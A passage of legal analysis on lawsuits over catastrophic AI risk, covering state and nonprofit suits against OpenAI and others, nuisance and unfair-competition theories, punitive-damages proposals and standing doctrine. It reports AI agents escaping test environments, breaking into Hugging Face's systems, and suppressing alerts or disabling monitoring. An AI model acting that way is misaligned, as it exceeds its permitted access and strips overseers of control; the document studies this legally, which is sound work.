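In September Uthmeier filed a motion that dealt much more directly with the danger Altman had described. It asks the judge to bar OpenAI, until the trial is over, from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The motion relies on the Hugging Face attack and on Altman's own words. Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that humans would keep control of them, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes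 Uthmeier calling the motion a rare request for an injunction "where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it".

OpenAI did not endorse the order Florida sought. A chief executive can want rules for the whole industry and still oppose an order that binds only his company. OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. It also said it wanted policies covering all AI companies.

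A party seeking an interim injunction normally has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, which is difficult when the harm would come from a model nobody has built yet. Uthmeier argues that Florida does not have to show this because its consumer statute expressly authorises injunctions, and that the state only has to show that it is likely to win.

In June, Florida requested orders covering children's data, warnings and misleading claims, but not a ban on new models. A judge might reasonably ask why the state should get more before the trial than it had requested if it won at trial. Uthmeier's best reply is probably that the June complaint also accused OpenAI of offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, and that outside approval would address this.

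### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other laws

Three of the five actions use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff can sue on any one of these grounds.

"Unlawful" is the broadest of them, because a court can treat a company's breach of almost any other statute or legal rule in the course of business as a violation of the UCL too. A claimant can often sue under the UCL over such a breach even if the other statute gives it no right to sue. For example, a landlord who ignores the housing code may face a UCL claim as well as a housing inspection.

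To sue an AI developer under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a claimant identifies another law that the developer has allegedly broken, shows that the breach was part of the developer's business, shows that the UCL entitles the claimant to sue, and asks for an order to stop the practice. The nonprofits cite public nuisance law as the law broken, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, cites California's law on access to computers.

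A practice can be "unfair" even if it breaks no other law. California courts have never settled on a single test for unfairness, but a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people pay for its risks. As evidence, it cites an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable economic argument, since a company that profits from risky testing while others pay for the protection will probably do too much of it. A judge would still have to decide how much testing is too much, and the word "unfair" gives little guidance on that.

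An attorney general can sue under the UCL without having lost anything, and can ask for civil penalties. Since 2004, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can ask only for an injunction and the return of what they lost. LASST and the four nonprofits all say they had to divert resources to deal with AI risks, and whether that counts as such a loss will be an early dispute in both cases. Nobody can claim ordinary damages under the UCL.

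### Is a dangerous AI system a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. The classic examples are a blocked highway and a polluted river. Under California law, the claimant has to show that:

- something harms health or interferes with people's use of property or comfortable enjoyment of life;
- it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once;
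- the interference is substantial, and unreasonable because the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct;
- the defendant caused it or helped to cause it.

Nuisance law is well suited to preventing future harm because the usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to find and remove lead paint from older houses, partly to protect children it had not yet poisoned, and the court did not need to know which children would have fallen ill.

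A technology company has also lost a nuisance case. In August 2026 New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty, Tom's Hardware reported. Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought nuisance law was the wrong tool for regulating the sale of products.

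California and the four nonprofits rely on nuisance but ask the judge to weigh different things. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objects to the way OpenAI tests its models. In his view, careless testing does too little good to justify exposing companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users to attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Unsafe testing is faster and cheaper than safer testing but has few other advantages. Bonta can therefore praise AI's potential for medicine and science, as he does in his complaint, without weakening his case.

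The nonprofits object to the models themselves. In their complaint, they call five practices unlawful, including using AI to improve AI and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). To win on that basis, they have to persuade a judge that the danger outweighs the benefits the next generation of models might bring to patients, researchers and businesses. If they are right about extinction, it clearly does, but the judge would first have to accept a forecast that experts disagree about. California can point to break-ins that have already happened.

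The nonprofits believe California law lets them ask for a freeze now instead of waiting for a mass-casualty event, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it begins, for instance by blocking a planned factory, but they have generally wanted convincing evidence that the harm will follow.

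Using the UCL also helps the nonprofits get around a restriction in nuisance law. In California, a private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, which would be very hard to show for human extinction. By treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, the nonprofits can argue that a loss of money or property is enough to let them sue.

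### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

California's computer-access statute makes it an offence to access someone else's computer knowingly and without permission, or to cause such access. It also lets the computer's owner sue for losses. LASST does not own Hugging Face's computers, so it needs the UCL to sue.

There is little doubt that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. It is harder to prove that this was done "knowingly". LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something that one strongly suspects, so carelessness is not enough. LASST also alleges that OpenAI switched off its agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks that they could not solve in the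 intended way.

The first version of the argument is bolder. Courts are used to attributing an employee's knowledge to the employer, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to know that it lacked permission. A judge can avoid that question by focusing on what the staff knew.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment. He also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July, OpenAI would struggle to call the Hugging Face attack a surprise. If most came later, they would be weak evidence of what staff knew in July, but they would make it much harder for the company to claim it didn't foresee another attack.

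#### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Since the start of 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot escape liability there by saying that nobody told the agent to attack anyone.

The rule doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI does. The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen what happened, or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI therefore cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the agents did it, but it can argue that its staff took reasonable care and that no reasonable engineer would have expected the escape.

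The rule may also be of limited use in these cases because it refers to harm that an AI system caused to the claimant. It would clearly apply if Hugging Face sued, but OpenAI could argue that it does not apply in the same way to a law group whose computers its agents never touched.

For catastrophic risk, the rule matters most as a statement of principle. As AI agents become more capable and independent, developers will be more tempted to say they are not responsible for what the agents do, and California has rejected that argument in advance.

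### Misleading claims about safety

Deception is the least demanding theory in these cases for a judge to decide. The claimant has to prove only that the company told the public one thing about safety and did another, not that a catastrophe is likely. Bonta says that OpenAI repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He alleges that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

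Deception claims may also bring the largest penalties. California can seek up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two OpenAI entities named in the case would owe about $400,000 between them (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Misleading statements can reach far more people, so they could produce far more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was so high because the company had sent out a huge number of misleading materials. The penalty against Meta in New Mexico came from 75,000 violations at $5,000 each.

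This theory is awkward for anyone mainly concerned about extinction, because it is hard to accuse OpenAI, Anthropic and others of hiding that risk when they have said publicly that their technology might destroy humanity. The nonprofits use the executives' warnings as proof that the companies know how dangerous their work is, while Florida and California rely more on the companies' reassurances. A claimant who uses both has to explain how the public could have been misled about a danger that the chief executive kept describing in interviews. The most likely answer is that the warnings were about AI in general, while the reassurances were about particular products and tests.

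A developer that loses a deception case might also comply by making fewer promises, without making its models any safer. Statutes that require developers to publish their safety plans, as California's and New York's now do, discourage this.

### What the companies say

OpenAI's main response to California's suit is that the state seems to have singled it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own systems, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, the Hindustan Times reported.

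Pointing to other companies with the same problem would be of limited value to OpenAI as a legal defence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places where they should not have been. Courts consider industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but they do not treat it as conclusive. In a famous American case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing their barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

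Pusateri's remark is more persuasive as a policy argument, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run the same tests. The nonprofits avoided this problem by suing five companies, but they have to prove their case against each one.

OpenAI and Bonta also disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case survives the early motions, discovery should settle the question. Evidence from one lawsuit can strengthen another. Florida's complaint draws on the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public in May during Elon Musk's trial against the company.

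### Suits over deaths and shootings

Most people who sue AI companies over physical harm do so because someone close to them has died, not to prevent a catastrophe. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has told a federal court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI replied to earlier accusations over the shooting that ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool and "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

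These claimants have an identifiable victim, a date and a record of the conversations, so they do not need to persuade anyone that a future disaster is probable. Usually the hardest thing to show is that the chatbot made a difference, since the person who fired the gun or took their own life also made a choice.

Their cases could still settle several questions that matter for catastrophic risk, including whether AI software is a product. If it is, a developer can be liable for a defective design without proof that the developer was careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character.AI, an AI companion company, after the death of a 14-year-old boy. She was willing to treat the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the chats.

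Another question is whether a developer owes a duty to strangers. The man killed at Florida State University was not ChatGPT's user, and most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be users either. A ruling that OpenAI should have foreseen and guarded against violence by its users would help the families of those victims and give developers a reason to take precautions now. Courts could also begin to define adequate testing. Florida alleges, for example, that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google.

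This would happen slowly, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Useful precedents have to come from appeals, and companies can prevent those by settling. Character.AI and Google, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle the 14-year-old's case and several others. Even a clear victory would concern harm that had already occurred, so it would not establish that a company breaks the law merely by creating a risk.

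### Pricing a disaster that nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposes using lawsuits over small accidents to discourage large ones in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He is concerned with disasters too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, and calls such risks uninsurable.

He proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Their size would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took.

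Suppose a company releases a model with a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident with $50 million of damage. At $10 million per death, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $10 million ($10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000). If the smaller accident happens, the company pays the $50 million to the victims and a further $1 billion in punitive damages ($10 million ÷ 0.01).

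Before release, the company faces a 1 per cent chance that the smaller accident will occur and it will have to pay the extra $1 billion. Its expected extra payment is therefore $10 million, equal to the expected cost of the disaster. If it could remove the flaw for $5 million, doing so would now save it money on average. Under ordinary liability it would not, because the company's expected bill would be only $500,000 (1 per cent of $50 million).

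The extra damages would apply only where precautions against the small accident would also make the large one less likely. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice would not qualify, but an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company seems a much better candidate. Florida has asked for conventional punitive damages against OpenAI, which punish a defendant for recklessness. Weil would award punitive damages even if the developer had not been reckless. He would also treat developing the most dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which a company is liable however careful it was.

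The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the punitive damages would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion. Experts on AI risk disagree by more than that. A jury would in effect be choosing between a large award and one that would destroy the company, based on which expert it found more convincing. Weil replies that ignoring the risk amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is surely wrong. That is fair, but overestimating the risk can destroy a company, and courts have reason to want better evidence before they do that.

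Constitutional law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation, and the award in the example is twenty times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. In Weil's favor, the Court has allowed juries to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, but it has never approved anything like an award for a hypothetical million deaths. A statute would be a safer basis for such awards than a judge's decision, and would probably be necessary to drop the requirement of recklessness.

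The method also depends on small accidents coming first. If an AI system's first serious failure were the catastrophe itself, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages. Developers would also have a strong motive to conceal minor incidents, since each could cost them a billion dollars. And once claims exceeded a company's assets, further increases would not deter it. Weil would address this last problem by requiring developers to carry insurance, which would at least put an insurer's money at stake.

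### Who can enforce the AI safety statutes?

California and New York have both passed laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, and both keep enforcement almost entirely in official hands.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, but employees who face retaliation for reporting a danger can bring their own claims.

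New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act gives private parties no right to sue. The version that the legislature originally passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban in favour of California's approach, which is mainly about transparency.

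These limits help explain why claimants in 2026 turned to older and vaguer laws. SB 53 sets penalties for breaking its rules, but does not explicitly authorize a judge to halt a model because it is too dangerous. Bonta brought his case under the UCL and nuisance law, which allow much broader orders.

A nonprofit might be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but no appeals court has decided the question. California's Supreme Court has let private claimants base UCL claims on statutes they could not enforce directly, unless the legislature meant to rule this out. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general. A nonprofit could argue that it was seeking an injunction, not a penalty, while a developer would argue that the legislature deliberately chose a single enforcer. If the nonprofit won, it could ask a judge to hold a developer to its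 own published safety plan, which is a much more concrete task than deciding whether superintelligence is a nuisance.

### A human-rights complaint about emissions

In December 2026, the environmental law charity ClientEarth and the organisation Leitmotiv made a rights-based complaint to UN human-rights experts about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions.

The experts are independent specialists who work for the UN Human Rights Council. Unlike a treaty body such as the Human Rights Committee, they can take up a complaint without a state's consent and write directly to a company. They can therefore take up a complaint about an American developer, even though the United States has never accepted individual complaints to the Committee. Complainants also do not have to meet the victim-status requirement that the Dutch and Polynesian applicants failed to meet over nuclear weapons.

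Despite this openness, the experts cannot issue binding orders. They can ask a company and its government for an explanation, and publish the letters and any replies. They rely largely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which say that companies should respect human rights but do not bind them as a treaty would.

This procedure is better suited to complaints about emissions than to complaints about a loss of control. Engineers can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses and how much carbon dioxide results, and governments already accept that warming harms people. A complaint about AI escaping human control could also be made this way, but the experts would first have to address the disputed question of how likely that is. After ClientEarth used the procedure to complain about the oil company Saudi Aramco, UN experts wrote to the company and its financiers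 in 2023 about the effects of fossil fuels on human rights. The letters made the experts' concerns public, but Aramco did not have to act on them.

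## Who may sue over a risk that everyone shares?

The more people a danger threatens, the harder it can be for any one of them to sue over it. If a factory poisons a family's well, the family has an obvious claim. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone faces the same risk as the rest of the population, and a judge may ask why this person should be the one to bring the case. The Dutch opponents of cruise missiles faced a similar difficulty at the Human Rights Committee over whether they qualified as victims.

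American law allows people to sue over a harm even if many others share it. If polluted water made a million people ill, each of them could sue. In 1973 the US Supreme Court reasoned that otherwise nobody could challenge the most harmful and widespread government actions. Suing is harder when a shared danger is also uncertain, because nobody can point to an injury that has happened or is about to happen.

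### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has developed a three-part test of standing from those words. The justices restated it in the Supreme Court of the United States' *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors who opposed abortion tried to make the government restrict the abortion drug mifepristone. A claimant must show:

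- an injury that is concrete (real, not abstract), personal to the claimant, and either actual or imminent;
- that the defendant's conduct caused the injury or probably will, which lawyers call traceability;
- that the order sought would probably redress it.

The test is meant to exclude people whose only objection to what someone else is doing is moral or political. The doctors in the mifepristone case neither prescribed nor took the drug, and all nine justices agreed that they could not sue.

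### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety campaigner in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, his article in Scientific American, explains that the proposals died early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He wanted the company to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures, including several it had once promised, such as devoting 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research.

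Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). She held that Hunt had not shown that he had a sufficient injury or that the order he wanted would probably redress the harms he feared.

Hunt alleged that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the "potential" to worsen inequality. Otake italicised those words and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The Supreme Court has sometimes required only a "substantial risk" of harm. Hunt would probably have lost under that standard too, because he had not shown how large the risk was or what it would do to him.

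He had not shown a personal injury either. He relied on his knowledge of AI safety and his long record of advocacy, but Otake held that expertise does not give someone a personal stake. She also objected that the risks would not affect him differently from other residents. That reason is less convincing than the others, since a concrete harm can support a lawsuit even if the plaintiff's neighbours suffer it too.

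On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that competitors with similar systems could keep operating in Hawaii whatever the court ordered, and Otake agreed. She did not discuss another weakness of the order, that a model escaping human control on a server in California would endanger Hawaii even if nobody in Honolulu could subscribe to ChatGPT.

Hunt's public trust claim failed because Hawaii's constitution requires the state and its subdivisions to protect natural resources, and OpenAI is a private company. Hunt had also cited the 2024 *Nāwahine* settlement as part of the legal framework for his case, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). In that settlement, young climate campaigners obtained promises from the state's transport department, so it was little help against a business.

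Otake let Hunt rewrite his four other claims, for public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked again for an urgent order. On 9 October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Legal news services do not appear to have reported a later ruling.

#### A court of law, not a town hall

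Otake cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* in support of her decision, describing it as the dismissal of a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. Her description makes the ruling sound more favorable to OpenAI than it was. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) argued that the company had violated people's property and privacy interests by collecting their data from the internet. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a later version because its 204 pages contained so many distractions that he could hardly assess the legal claims, as Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*.

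Chhabria told the claimants that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024) reports that he also gave them 21 days to try again. *Cousart* is therefore weak authority on who may sue over catastrophic risk. It is more useful as a warning about how to draft a complaint, because the claimants had obscured an ordinary privacy case with their worries about AI.

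### The computer manager and the missiles

A more important precedent for Otake was a case about accidental nuclear war. Clifford Johnson, who managed computers at Stanford University in the 1980s, objected to launch on warning, a procedure for firing American missiles once sensors detected a Soviet attack, before any warhead had exploded. He thought the warning system's computers were too prone to error for this. He had some evidence, because faults in the American system had produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980, though officers recognised them in time.

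Johnson's first lawsuit failed in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reports that an appeals court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal judges may not give advisory opinions. He sued again, arguing that the policy threatened his life without due process of law and took away Congress's power to declare war.

The appeals court rejected this case as well. Judge Beezer (1988) wrote in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* that any inference about the effects of nuclear strategy was speculative at best. He called the injury hypothetical and "pervasively shared", and said Johnson's computer expertise was irrelevant. A lower court had dismissed the case as a political question, but the appeals judges did not need to decide whether that was right.

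Otake quoted the passage on expertise 37 years later. The rule is partly sensible, because a person who understands a danger is not necessarily more exposed to it. But it is awkward that somebody with a minor physical complaint can sue, while the people best able to explain a technical risk to a judge find that their expertise does not help them qualify to sue.

In a 1978 case that the judges discussed in *Johnson*, the Supreme Court let people living near planned nuclear power stations challenge a law that capped the industry's liability for accidents, though they lost on the merits. The residents had standing because the stations would warm lakes they used and release small amounts of radiation, so the Court did not have to decide whether the chance of a meltdown was enough for standing.

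The other case concerned radio towers that the Air Force was building to keep communications working during a nuclear war. People who lived near the towers or used the land had standing to sue, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988). But the judges held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building the towers.

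Someone who lives beside a noisy data centre could try the same approach to AI, since the noise would be a concrete and personal injury. But the radio-tower case suggests that a judge might hear the noise complaint and still decline to consider what the computers inside might do to humanity.

### Attorneys general and state courts

Article III binds only federal courts, so state courts can set their own rules on standing, and some are much more generous. Hunt argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court lets people with expertise and long involvement in a public issue sue, but Otake had to apply the federal rule. All of Hunt's claims arose under Hawaiian law, so he could have sued in state court. He chose federal court because he thought it suited a matter of interstate commerce, and that choice probably hurt his case more than any other he made.

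OpenAI might have moved a state case to federal court, since it and Hunt come from different states. But if a federal judge then finds that the claimant lacks standing, the case usually goes back to state court, so the company gains little except a delay.

An attorney general can sue without showing a personal injury. A state has its own interest in making people obey its laws, and its legislature can authorise an official to enforce them before anybody is hurt. The plaintiff in the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI is the state's legal department, not a ChatGPT user. Because a state does not count as a citizen of any state, OpenAI could not move Florida's case to federal court merely because the parties came from different places. It had to look for a question of federal law instead.

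The disadvantage is that the decisions rest with one official, usually an elected politician. An attorney general may ignore a danger, sue for publicity or settle on easy terms, and residents generally cannot force them to do otherwise.

Strict federal standing rules can also protect a state attorney general. In April 2025 the federal government sued Hawaii to stop it from suing fossil-fuel companies. Hawaii sued the companies the next day. In the federal case, Hawaii argued that the government lacked standing, and a federal judge dismissed the case (U.S. District Court, *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). If the federal government tried to stop a state from suing an AI developer, the state could raise the same objection.

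### Can staff time count as lost property?

Until 2004, California let anybody sue under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the general public. Business groups complained that lawyers who had no client with a loss were threatening small firms, and voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The loss can be trivial, but an association must now have suffered one itself and can no longer rely on its members' losses.

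In a dispute about health insurance, the state's Supreme Court considered what such a loss might be. Aetna had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they referred too many patients to providers outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time writing a guide for members, taking up doctors' cases with Aetna and asking regulators to act. It sued two years after learning of the policy.

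The association had not paid anyone extra, because its staff were on salaries. Justice Evans (2023), in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, nevertheless held for a unanimous court that diverted staff time can be lost property. An organisation has only so many hours, and those it spends on one problem are not available for another. She set three conditions:

1. The organisation has a genuine mission that existed before the dispute.
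2. The business practice threatens that mission.
3. The organisation spends the time or money to counter the threat, not to prepare its UCL lawsuit.

Aetna objected that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to oppose the policy. Evans replied that Aetna could easily have foreseen that a medical association would defend its doctors. Aetna also imagined a group called "Californians for Fair Competition", which could campaign briefly on any subject and then sue. Evans thought such a group would struggle to prove it had a real mission apart from litigation. The ruling let the association's case continue but left its evidence about the hours for trial.

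A year later the US Supreme Court was much less receptive to the same idea. The medical associations in the mifepristone case said they had spent heavily on studies, petitions and public education, at the expense of other work. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", because otherwise every group in America could challenge almost any federal policy by spending a dollar to oppose it.

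The associations had relied on *Havens*, a 1982 precedent in which a landlord gave false information to Black employees of a housing charity. The justices said *Havens* was different because the lies had directly disrupted the charity's counselling service. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that the Court had in effect abandoned *Havens*.

That matters in California because Evans had relied on *Havens* and the federal decisions that followed it, and because Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law. An AI company can argue that California courts should therefore follow the federal courts when they narrow what counts as an injury. The nonprofits can answer that Evans was interpreting a California statute, and that only the California Supreme Court can overrule the 2023 decision. The nonprofits have the stronger argument in a trial court, where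 the judge must follow that decision, but they are less secure on appeal.

### The two nonprofit suits of 2026

Both nonprofit lawsuits depend on this theory. It is a clever approach to catastrophic risk because it lets plaintiffs rely on a small injury that has already happened instead of an uncertain future one. A charity can use timesheets to show the hours its staff have spent on AI risk, even though nobody can prove today that AI will kill them.

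Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) says in its complaint that it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to teach regulators, civil society and the public about the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It does not claim that OpenAI's agents broke into LASST's own computers. OpenAI has called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

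OpenAI can argue that the justices rejected exactly these costs in the mifepristone case. It can also question the timing, since the medical association worked on its problem for two years before suing, while LASST sued about ten weeks after the attack became public. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that once Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue, it was important that "somebody do it". OpenAI can quote this remark, which could suggest that the group was looking for a case to bring.

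LASST has reasonable answers. Whitmer was explaining why the group went to court, not why it had earlier spent time briefing regulators. California's rule has no minimum period, and the medical association's letters to regulators were advocacy too. In an earlier California case, an animal charity had standing to sue a restaurant over foie gras after the charity's staff spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce a ban. LASST will mainly need to show which hours it spent on public education and which on the lawsuit.

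The four nonprofits suing five AI companies make the same kind of claim, as Boston 25 News reported. Public Citizen has campaigned against dangerous products since the 1970s, so it should have no trouble proving that it had a genuine earlier mission. An organisation set up to work on AI risk is more closely connected to the subject but may find it harder to name another project it gave up.

They must also link the loss to each company. Time spent on the dangers of AI in general is poor evidence that SpaceXSI's conduct caused the spending. LASST does not have this difficulty because it is suing one company over one incident.

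The UCL's standing rule does not include the federal requirement of redressability, so the companies cannot have the case dismissed for lack of standing merely because developers in China would continue. A similar argument defeated Hunt. The companies can still raise the point later, when the judge decides whether a freeze would do enough good to justify it.

Under the California rule, the right to argue in court about human extinction can depend on a few hours of office work, which may seem absurd. Defenders of the rule can correctly reply that standing determines only who may start a case, not how serious the case is. But the rule still favours organisations with staff and good records over an ordinary resident who faces the same danger.

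### Choosing who may speak for everyone

Under the European Court of Human Rights' *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule, a qualified association can bring a climate case even if it has suffered no loss and none of its members counts as a victim. The court considers whether the association is fit to represent the people at risk, whereas California's judges look at what it has spent. The European test is more sensible for a shared danger, but the court has so far limited it to climate change, while California's rule applies to any business practice.

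Federal courts in the United States let an association sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. This rule would not have helped Hunt, because an association whose members all have speculative injuries has no standing either. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in the mifepristone case that letting associations sue for their members may be unconstitutional.

Legislatures can also create a right to sue. Hunt relied on a famous American example, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and others wanted the federal Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Supreme Court let the state sue by five votes to four, although nobody could say how much the regulation would slow global warming. Congress had authorised challenges of this kind, and the majority held that a claimant with such a procedural right need not meet "all the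 normal standards for redressability and immediacy".

Otake correctly distinguished the case because no statute gave Hunt a similar right. But the majority in that case had also reasoned that a court order can redress an injury by reducing a problem without solving it. That reasoning would help someone suing one large AI developer among several. It would not have helped Hunt, because Massachusetts was already losing coastal land to the sea and he had no comparable loss.

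Congress could pass a law that lets people challenge a regulator's failure to act on AI, but it cannot remove the requirement that plaintiffs in federal court show a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided a case against a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages, although Congress had given all of them a right to sue. For the others, the risk that somebody might see the false report was not enough. The Court accepted that a risk can support an injunction if it is substantial and imminent.

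State legislatures have more freedom to decide who may sue in their own courts. Under California's Proposition 65, approved in 1986, any person can sue a business that fails to warn people about certain toxic chemicals. The person suing need not have been injured, but must give officials 60 days' notice and cannot go ahead if officials are already prosecuting the case. Businesses have long complained that some lawyers use this law mainly to extract settlements. A similar law for AI safety would need a way to discourage that, such as allowing only established organisations to sue.

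### Should irreversible harm change the rule?

A democratic justification for strict standing rules is that people who lose in the legislature should try to win the next election rather than sue. In the mifepristone case, the justices wrote that federal courts should not become a place where 330 million people can bring every objection to government policy. They accepted that strict rules delay some court decisions and prevent others, and they rejected the argument that somebody must have standing simply because otherwise nobody could sue.

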